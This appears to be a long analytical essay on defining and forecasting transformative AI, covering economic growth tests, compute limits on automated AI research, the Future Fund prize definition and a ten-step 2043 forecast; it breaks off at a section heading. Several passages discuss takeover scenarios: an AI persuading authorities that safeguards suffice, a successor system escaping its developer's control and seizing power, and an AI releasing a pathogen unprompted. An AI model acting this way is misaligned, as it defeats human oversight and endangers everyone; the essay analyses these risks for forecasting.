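AI research could be automated long before the changes in science and industry that people expect to follow. A growth test avoids this problem by measuring only the economy, not what AI systems can do. Under this test, AI is transformative once it makes world output grow many times faster than it used to. The test doesn't require deciding which jobs matter most, and it uses a number instead of a comparison with the industrial revolution.

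The usual threshold is growth of 30% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) assessed how likely "explosive growth" was to start before 2100, defining it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the world economy's total annual output. An accompanying blog post, Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), expresses the threshold as a doubling time. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so it doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% it would double every two or three.

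Davidson took the possibility seriously because of the long-run record. Growth in the richest countries has been steady for 150 years, but over 10,000 years world growth has sped up enormously. For most of that time, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer societies began having fewer children. AI that can do people's work might restore it, because a growing economy could build more AI workers. This could start in AI research or just as easily with AI taking over the work in warehouses and accounts departments.

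### From growth rates to dates

Output that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Forecasters' thresholds are easier to compare as doubling times.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy since 1900, for comparison | 3% | 23 years |
| Christiano's slower doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's definition | 20–30% | 2.6 to 3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | over 30% | under 2.6 years |
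| Christiano's faster doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Paul Christiano uses doubling times for world output to define the speed of the transition, not transformative AI itself. He calls the transition slow if output finishes doubling over a four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Cotra's definition has two versions. In the one that Davidson gives in his full report for Open Philanthropy, transformative AI drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), quotes a version that requires only that the AI would cause a tenfold acceleration if people used it wherever that was profitable. A model that nobody has deployed can meet this second version, so a forecast that uses it gives the date when the capability exists rather than the date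 when growth accelerates.

A forecaster could also set the bar at a multiple of productivity growth. Epoch AI puts growth in American output per worker at about 1.9% a year since 1988, so ten times that rate would be 19%, a doubling every four years. Total factor productivity, which captures the growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, grew by only about 0.8% a year. Ten times that is 8%, a doubling every nine years. "Ten times faster" is a much lower bar for total factor productivity than for output per worker. Neither measures total output, which also grows when there are more workers.

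The choice of threshold changes the date much more if growth rises gradually than if it jumps. If growth is 3% in 2030 and the rate doubles every five years, it passes 10% in about 2039, 20% in about 2044 and 30% in about 2047. If growth instead jumps from 3% to 300%, as in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, it passes all these thresholds at almost the same time.

The growth test also mostly solves the attribution problem in the comparison with the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo asks what else could speed up the world economy in the next twenty years, and finds space mining, fusion power and 3D printing all unlikely to do so. If output grew by 30% a year, few people would dispute that AI was the cause. National statistical offices would in effect decide whether the test had been met. They publish growth figures after the year ends and later revise them, but revisions are unlikely to reduce 30%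 to 3%.

### Why leave AI research out?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI would create more economic value outside research than within it. They still accept that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

Erdil and Barnett base their argument on American growth data. By official estimates, privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Publicly funded research added about as much. Together they contributed 0.4 of the 1.9 points of annual growth in output per worker, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of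 existing knowledge. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a given percentage increase in labour across the economy raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in research. They conclude that if AI can do both research and ordinary work, most of its value will come from ordinary work.

These figures are less decisive than they look. Erdil and Barnett also say that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Research then has a fifth of the effect for about a twentieth of the wage bill, so an additional AI worker might well add more to output in a laboratory than in an office. The research workforce has also never grown a thousandfold, so we can't infer from research's past contribution what would happen if it did. Their point about incentives is stronger. Most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that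 paid for it, so AI companies may earn more by selling AI for office work than for research.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks from an official list of what medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, but for only one of the five most important. The others require handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, planning long studies or working with other people. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs. They therefore expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it fully takes over research, the reverse of the order in Karnofsky's and Cotra's accounts.

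That works well for medicine but poorly for AI research, which involves no toxic materials and takes place almost entirely on computers. The order of automation also looks different so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. AI companies, meanwhile, report that AI systems do a large and growing part of their research. The companies may be overstating that share, and Erdil and Barnett were writing about *full* automation, which hasn't happened anywhere. But the automation of AI research at least doesn't appear to be lagging behind that of the rest of the economy.

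The survey does support the more general argument that adoption, not invention, sets the pace of economic change. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4% over the following three years. As with electricity in American factories, firms have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive, and they can't do this as fast as a laboratory can release a model. Politics can slow economic change further. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anyone who thinks adoption sets the pace has good reason to use a growth test, because they could infer little from AI's capabilities about when the world will change.

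A forecaster can leave AI research out of the definition and still expect fast growth eventually. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to eventually double every year or two. They put their timelines at 2045 or later. When Patel pressed them on remote work, Erdil said he meant AI able to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely, and Besiroglu put his own date about five years, or 20%, sooner. Both therefore expect AI to become transformative by the growth test without the feedback loop that would justify counting AI research.

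### Could the growth figures come too late?

Kokotajlo objects that growth may be the wrong thing to wait for. He cares about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This might come when someone deploys a dangerous system, or earlier, or through a gradual loss of influence. He thinks it could easily come years before growth speeds up.

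His argument doesn't depend on any single scenario. Growth speeds up some time after AI acquires one set of abilities, and the point of no return comes some time after it acquires another. The two dates can differ because either set of abilities may arrive first, and either may take longer to have its effects. Suppose AI that could speed up growth arrives in 2030, but factories, products and regulators need six years to adapt. If AI capable of seizing political power arrives in 2033 and needs one year to do so, the point of no return comes in 2034 and growth speeds up in 2036.

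He gives several reasons why the political effects might come sooner. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace ordinary workers but could still guide a political faction. Accelerating the whole economy may also require new factories and supply chains, which take time to build, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. And an AI with dangerous aims might only need to persuade the authorities that existing safeguards work and that the people asking for more are paranoid.

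Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. The acceleration associated with the industrial revolution got going around 1850. Someone looking for a transformation in world output would have missed the one that had already determined who would rule much of the world. The example is suggestive, but partly because it uses world totals. Growth will presumably speed up in a few leading countries first, so a test based on the leading economy would give an earlier warning. Kokotajlo says that the analogy is far from perfect and that growth could also come first.

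Regulation could widen the gap between AI's capabilities and economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a forum post, raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist for years without making people much richer. Output is also an imperfect measure of AI's benefits to people. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that consumers value AI chatbots at substantially more than the companies earn from them, and output figures mostly miss that difference.

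Only one of Kokotajlo's scenarios directly involves automating AI research. In his research "sonic boom", AI tools improve research tools so quickly that by the time one generation has raised growth above 3%, several better generations exist, and at least one is dangerous. In most of the other scenarios, persuasion or political skill could do the damage before anyone automates AI research. His essay is a good argument against using growth to decide when to act, but a weak one for using automated AI research, or any other particular milestone, instead.

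Kokotajlo is willing to give up a measurable test because he would rather work hard to sharpen a definition that captures what matters than have a precise one that doesn't. A forecaster who wants others to be able to check the forecast may reasonably choose differently.

### What a shortage of computers does

To study how far extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers, economists use a production function. Let *L* be research labour, human and artificial together, and *E* the computing power available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. Research effort is then

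*R* = [*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*E*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The number *a* is labour's initial weight, which equals labour's share of research spending if the company divides its money sensibly. The **elasticity of substitution**, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra computers. Between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a ceiling. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling (at exactly 1, the formula becomes *L^a* × *E*^(1−*a*)).

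The other quantity that matters is *r*, the return to research, measured here as the percentage improvement in algorithms that each 1% increase in research effort eventually produces. If effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, *r* is 1.

The loop works like this, if the company never buys another chip:

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient, so the same chips can run 1% more AI researchers.
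2. Research effort rises by *w*%, where *w* is labour's current weight in research.
3. Algorithms eventually improve by another *r* × *w*%.

Progress keeps accelerating if *r* × *w* is greater than 1. If computing power didn't matter, *w* would be 1 and the condition would simply be *r* > 1, the version introduced earlier in connection with Chan and colleagues. When computing power does matter, *w* changes as the AI workforce grows:

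*w* = *aL*^ρ / [*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*E*^ρ].

Suppose a company starts with labour's weight at one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about this share of the cost of training models. Suppose also that *r* is 1.5, near the middle of the estimates from past data, and that AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the company's computers stay the same.

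| | Strong compute limit (σ = 0.7) | Weak compute limit (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort with 100 times the labour | 2.2 times | 10.9 times |
| Research effort with unlimited labour | 2.6 times | no limit |
| Labour's weight, before and after | 0.33 → 0.06 | 0.33 → 0.70 |
| *r* × *w*, before and after | 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 1.05 |

With the strong limit, the new researchers mostly wait for computers. Labour becomes so plentiful that adding more barely helps, and the loop gets weaker. With the weak limit, the company finds ways to use labour instead of experiments, so labour matters more and more, and the loop becomes strong enough to keep accelerating once the workforce has grown 64-fold. The required growth is very sensitive to *r*, falling to 11-fold at *r* = 1.9 and rising to a thousandfold at *r* = 1.2.

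In Cotra's example, human researchers needed ten more years to build a scientist AI. If ideas didn't get harder to find, the speed-ups in the table would cut that wait to about four and a half years with the strong limit and eleven months with the weak one. Her reason for counting automated AI research is much better if the limit is weak.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Erdil and Barnett take a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and calculate that it would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the example above, an explosion never starts because labour's weight is too low. If that weight were 80%, progress would accelerate only until the AI workforce had grown fivefold, which is consistent with their calculation. They also point out that algorithms have improved fastest in the field where experimental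 computing power has grown fastest, with both rising three- or fourfold a year. But factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that AI research could have a σ of 1 or more.

The direct evidence is no better. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate σ for AI companies from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. The best evidence would come from giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. If that were too expensive, a company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be rough, but they could narrow the disagreement, which now ranges from fizzle to explosion.

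### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with the data that exist. Two of the nine co-authors described their purpose in a research note for METR (2026). They want to know whether to expect AI capabilities, which have already grown rapidly for five years, to speed up further. Their condition resembles the one above, but it counts how capable the AI systems are as well as how many of them a company can run. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computers if

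(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They set the first factor to 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, so the loop accelerates if seven more points are enough to triple research effort again, or roughly 15% per point. One point separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8, so for the loop to accelerate, adopting the newer model would have to make Anthropic's whole research effort about 15% more productive.

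Cunningham and colleagues found no good measurement of the actual gain, so they made a rough estimate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Studies from the start of that period didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the required 15%. Meeting the condition over the whole period would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

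The estimate is generous in one respect, because they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and that figure covers only human labour. If labour is a third of research effort and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

The 9% estimate may also be too low, because an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, growth would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, but they also list a newer estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share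 of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. The finding that the loop is too weak today is a reasonable best guess, but changing one input can reverse it.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI will probably be better at improving some algorithms than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". If training a model takes two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other soon accounts for most of the cost. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating a few months of rapid progress as the start of an explosion.

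Chan and colleagues put more emphasis on what could happen next. Their September 2026 paper has more than 20 authors, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They see preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. This is compatible with Cunningham's result, which concerns today's partly automated research, because Chan and colleagues mainly consider fully automated research, where the AI workforce could be a thousand times larger than the human one. If σ is high enough, moving from partial to full automation could turn a weak loop into a strong one, as in the example above.

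The researchers don't treat an intelligence explosion as certain, and the company scientists among them signed the paper in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper, they want companies to report, among other things, the automated share of research, the pace of AI progress, how research spending is divided and how far AI makes high-stakes research decisions. All of these measures concern what happens inside AI companies. Economic output figures are of little use to someone who shares the researchers' worry, because they would show an explosion only after it had begun.

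Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit that earlier models mostly leave out, which is the time it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. Some economists, including Cunningham's group, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. But if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, no more than twelve generations fit into any year.

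Such a floor would still allow a lot of change. Ord describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. This growth could easily count as an explosion under the looser definition of years of progress in months. His result weakens the most extreme forecasts more than it weakens the case for counting automated AI research as transformative AI.

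### From better algorithms to a larger economy

AI research could accelerate without much effect on economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow kind. AI might become superb at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as optimizing code or proving theorems, and remain mediocre at work where success is hard to measure or training data are scarce. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster while output grew at nearly its usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that narrow progress could spill over, for example if a system optimizing a benchmark score found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

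In a narrow acceleration, a forecaster who counts automated AI research would say that transformative AI had arrived, while one who uses the growth test would still be waiting, perhaps for decades. They would differ because the AI lacked the abilities that the rest of the economy needs, not because of Kokotajlo's lag between a capability and its effects.

Another feedback loop runs through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which buys the chips and data needed to make AI more capable still. If the compute limit is strong, this may be the only loop that can continue for long, in which case AI would have to be useful to paying customers before its progress could speed up much. Erdil and Barnett similarly argue that AI could relieve a chip shortage only by working throughout the chip industry and probably in the industries that supply it.

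Cunningham and colleagues point out that the output in this loop can be the revenue of a single company, so AI progress could speed up without much growth in the wider economy. If one company's revenue rose from $50 billion to $500 billion a year, it could buy many more chips and speed up its research considerably. The increase would be less than half a percent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, far too little to register on Davidson's test.

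## The Future Fund prize and its strict definition

Davidson's test would also miss an AI that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to produce output. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments about AGI under a definition that explicitly covers this case. The definition sets a very high bar for economic change, but an AI can also qualify without economic change.

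### What entrants had to argue about

Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, gave his probabilities for three propositions and offered money to anyone whose published analysis changed those probabilities enough.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Moves that would win $500,000 | Moves that would win $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | to 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
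| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | to 30% | none offered |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it leads to human extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future | 15% | to 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

He described these as fair betting odds, reached by blending several intuitive models. His reasons for the dates included uncertainty about how much computation AGI needs and likely further progress in hardware and algorithms. He didn't list the possibility that AI might speed up its own development. About a month earlier, Cotra had given transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040, using a less demanding definition based on automated AI research. Beckstead, who knew she had moved her dates earlier, gave a 20% chance by 2043 to something much harder to achieve. The two also weighed the evidence differently, so the difference in definitions explains only part of the gap between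 their forecasts.

The fund kept the final decision on prizes, with a panel of superforecasters reviewing some entries. The judges would decide whether an argument was persuasive, not whether AGI had arrived, so the definition could be vaguer than resolution criteria. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

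### Two routes to AGI

The definition starts from an imagined world in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor". In that world, any job that a person can do can also be done by some computer program, not necessarily the same one each time, for $25 an hour or less. Companies could consist entirely of AI managers and AI workers.

AI systems that don't create exactly this world still count as AGI if they "power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". Beckstead allowed that this could happen while people still did some jobs, such as giving emotional support. He thought PASTA, Karnofsky's AI that automates science and technology, would "probably count", but called that an empirical question. Whether automated AI research counts is also an empirical question, because it would count only if the AI it led to changed the world as much as cheap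 substitutes for every worker would.

The other way to meet the definition is through catastrophe, since human extinction or a drastic limit on humanity's future potential "automatically counts", even if growth never speeds up. Beckstead wanted entrants to think about "the overall level of weirdness" instead of relying on one measure such as gross world product.

Since either route is enough, the catastrophe clause can only raise the probability of AGI. It also raises the probability of catastrophe *given* AGI, which was one of the fund's other questions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that AI transforms the economy by 2070, and that people then lose control of it in 15% of those cases (6% overall). Suppose there is another 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe without transforming the economy first. Including the clause raises the probability of AGI from 40% to 42%,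 and the risk given AGI from 15% to 8/42, or 19%. Two people who expect the same futures could therefore disagree about how dangerous AGI is because one of them forgot the clause.

### A virus and a laboratory

A commenter on the announcement asked whether AGI would count as developed under the clause if someone used AI to create a synthetic virus that they couldn't have made without it, and the virus wiped out humanity or drastically curtailed its future.

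By the wording, it has, because an AI system powered the catastrophe. The commenter thought it should not count, since the cause was a narrow AI and a human being. They had the same worry about the economic route. A company that employed people and used a lot of AI might transform the world, but they thought this should count only if its AI systems together were as general as a single AGI.

Beckstead agreed about the virus and admitted that he hadn't expressed the point perfectly. He would probably count a case in which the AI somehow formed the intention itself, then developed and released the pathogen without human direction, even if it still couldn't produce as much as full automation of labour would. Under the published definition, a large enough catastrophe was sufficient, but his answer also makes it matter whether a person or an AI system directed it.

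Suppose an AI company fully automates its research, and within a year its systems produce a far more capable successor. The successor escapes the company's control and seizes power while the world economy is still growing at 3% a year. This would count as AGI under the prize's wording. Beckstead's reply suggests he would count it too, because the successor acted without human direction.

If a small group used the same successor to set up a permanent dictatorship, the answer would be less clear. The announcement lists concentration of power among the main dangers of AI, and such a dictatorship could drastically limit humanity's future. But people would be directing the AI, as in the virus case. One could still argue that the case qualifies by the first route, because an AI able to give a few people control of the world would have powered a profound transformation "in economic terms or otherwise".

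| What happens | Under the published wording | Under Beckstead's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to make a virus that destroys humanity | AGI | Not AGI |
| An AI makes and releases the virus on its own initiative | AGI | Probably AGI |
| Automated AI research leads to an AI that seizes power for itself | AGI | Probably AGI, by extension |
| Automated AI research leads to an AI that people use to seize power permanently | AGI | Unclear |
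| Automated AI research leads to somewhat better AI and nothing more | Not AGI | Not AGI |

Automating AI research is not itself the event that counts in any of these cases. If it happens in 2041 and the successor seizes power in 2045, a forecaster using Cotra's 2022 definition could give the date as 2041, provided AI progress had sped up manyfold by then. Under the Future Fund's definition, the later systems that caused the catastrophe count instead. This seems right for forecasting whether AI will be catastrophic, but it is less useful for forecasting when the danger begins. The clause answers Kokotajlo's complaint that growth can miss the event that matters most, but not his complaint that growth comes too late, because extinction also comes too late.

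### Open Philanthropy drops the catastrophe clause

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 for six winning essays. Entrants had to address either the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. An anonymous panel of the organisation's staff judged each essay by how much it informed their thinking. Panelists' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

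A footnote defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" after fast, affordable training, at about the cost of human labor or less. This definition measures capability, so the economy doesn't have to change, and the AI doesn't have to know how to do the tasks yet, as long as someone could train it quickly and cheaply. But a catastrophe no longer counts automatically. If an AI company's automated research produced a system that seized power but still couldn't do plumbing, it might not qualify under the strict wording.

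That result would be awkward, because the organisers said in the same footnote that their real interest was the potential existential threat. They tried to avoid it by also welcoming essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA, so entrants could choose between very different targets.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, chose the main definition and applied it strictly. They took it to mean AI that does nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. An AI that was cleverer than people but expensive would not qualify, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. They listed ten events that would all have to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

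| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
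| Caution or trouble caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the pessimism comes from steps two to five, which together cut the probability by a factor of 57, while the five possible derailments together cut it by a factor of less than three.

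The cost step lowers the paper's forecast more than any other single step. It requires hardware and software together to improve at least a hundred-thousandfold. In a long critique in the discussion of the paper, Paul Christiano read the underlying estimate as 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second for the useful work of a human brain. Cotra's central estimate was 10^15. If running an AI worker takes a hundred thousand times more computation than Cotra thought, getting the price down to $25 an hour within twenty years looks very hard.

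Physical labour also matters beyond the robot step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn practical jobs quickly, because simulations of the real world are never perfect and real-world mistakes are expensive. One of them struggled to imagine how a program could become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children. A self-driving car can't learn the way a Go program does, by playing millions of games against itself overnight. They pointed out that self-driving systems were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite huge investment. This delay matters more the later AGI arrives, since AGI invented in 2038 would leave only a few years to train it for nearly every human job.

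Their evidence on robots was simple and rather good. Many people would operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet almost nobody hires them to do it. Since human minds are already available to control the robots, the problem must lie largely in the robots themselves. Christiano replied that how good the robots need to be depends on how good the AI is, and that sufficiently powerful AI, well beyond human level, could manage with existing robot bodies.

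### The same steps for AI research alone

AI research doesn't involve physical jobs such as teaching swimming, so automating it doesn't require cheap robots. It also needs far fewer workers than the whole economy, so AI could take it over without enough chips to replace most of the world's labour. The table below uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities to illustrate the effect of removing the steps that matter less for AI research. They did not make this forecast themselves.

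| Steps kept | Result by 2043 |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.4% |
| All except robots and mass production of chips | 1.4% |
| Also without learning faster than humans | 3.6% |
| Also without the $25 limit | 23% |

The last row keeps only the steps for algorithms and derailments. Dropping the price limit is too generous, because AI that cost a million dollars an hour would automate very little. But the limit should be looser. A researcher who costs a company $1 million a year and works 2,000 hours costs $500 an hour, twenty times the paper's limit. Removing the chip step is also debatable because, as earlier sections discuss, research might not speed up without more computing power for experiments.

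Other adjustments would raise the results. The 60% probability for algorithms is for AI that can learn nearly any human task, and algorithms that only have to do AI research should be easier to invent. The derailments would also matter less if the automation came well before 2043. With these probabilities, changing the definition from automating nearly all work to automating only AI research could raise the forecast from well under 1% to around Beckstead's 20%, without any new evidence about AI.

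### Can the steps be multiplied?

One reader objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent, and that cheap AI and mass production of chips clearly are not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps were strongly correlated, but they had allowed for this by using conditional probabilities. Their 46% for chip production assumes that AGI already exists and is cheap to run, and they would have given a much lower figure without that assumption. They are right on this point, because conditional probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the events are independent.

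Christiano's objection is harder to answer. He thought the steps weren't all necessary, because unusually good progress in one area can make up for poor progress in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and symmetrically distributed, the sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only one time in 32.

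Conditional probabilities don't fix this. Suppose AI becomes cheap enough if algorithms and chips together improve 100,000-fold. Algorithms might improve 1,000-fold and chips 100-fold, or algorithms 10,000-fold and chips tenfold. A list that requires chips to improve at least 100-fold rules out the second case, even if its probabilities are conditioned on progress in algorithms. Christiano accepted that his criticism was partly unfair to the cost step, where the paper combines hardware with software and considers algorithms much more efficient than the brain. The criticism applies better to robots, where cleverer AI could compensate for worse machines.

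He also thought the paper treated delays as barriers. A war over Taiwan wouldn't make AGI impossible, so he questioned multiplying by 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that the 70% was the chance that war would not delay AGI *beyond 2043*. They expected AGI, if it came in time, to come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the date. This is coherent, but it makes the derailment figures depend on the pessimism of the earlier steps. If AGI were otherwise due in 2033, a five-year war would postpone it to 2038, which is still before the deadline. Christiano added that if the list includes factors that delay AGI, it should also include some that speed it up.

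A long list of steps also makes it easy to reach a low answer. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which seems like reasonable uncertainty about each step. The mean would have to be 79% for a final answer of 10%, and 93% for 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders felt that even 10% required unreasonably high probabilities. But a probability that seems too high for a step on its own may be reasonable once the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed the risk of overlooking this, which forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy, in their paper.

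The largest disagreement was about AI research. Christiano thought that automating research and development would "radically shorten timelines to AGI". He argued that a person needs about 20 years of experience to learn to do research, so an AI that learned no more efficiently but ran ten times faster would need two years. It could then help to solve the remaining problems, including robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than people could be a "huge accelerant". They described how it might lead to the swimming instructor, by first becoming excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and only then teaching children to swim. They considered the rate of self-improvement the biggest crux, and said that if it were high, their probabilities would look too low and too independent.

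The low figure therefore depends on both the strict definition and a judgment that automated AI research won't quickly lead to AI that meets it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled world output. Christiano blamed the contest's organisers for asking about such an extreme target. He preferred to forecast AI with the economic impact of a simulated human at a given price, because people and AI systems can each be very productive without being able to do everything the other can.

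### Which of the judgments have events overtaken?

Nobody can test the overall forecast until 2043, but some of the reasoning behind it is already out of date. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that GPT-4 was making one of them more productive at programming, and they expected models to be "leagues better" over the next twenty years. Models became that much better at programming and AI research in about three years.

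The cost estimate now looks the least accurate, at least for AI research. AI chips perform very roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. If human-level research took 10^20, as Christiano's reading implies, each AI worker would occupy at least 10,000 chips, and no company could afford to run thousands of them. Yet by OpenAI's count, AI agents already put in several workdays for every workday of a human researcher. The agents don't yet do everything the researcher does, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied believing that AI needs a precise simulation of the brain, but useful research work evidently needs far less computation than their estimate suggests. Christiano had put the uncertainty at "something like 50-50". If the probability for the cost step is raised from 16% to 50%, the strict forecast, which multiplies all ten steps, is still only 1.2%.

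The doubts about learning have weakened less evenly. They hardly apply to code, because a computer can check much of the work without acting in the physical world. Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only after the years of real driving that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought such skills would require. Their judgments about robots still look reasonable, because no cheap machine can yet do most human physical jobs.

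## Surveys of AI researchers

Cotra, Beckstead, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagree about AI as well as about definitions, so their dates can't show how much the definition alone changes a forecast. A survey can show this if its organisers randomly divide a large number of researchers into groups and give each group a different definition. The groups should have similar beliefs on average, so any large difference between their dates comes from the definitions.

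AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The first survey went to researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, responded.

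The third wave was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for a survey that took roughly 16 minutes, and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. Each respondent got a random selection of the questions, so most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers.

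### Every task or every occupation

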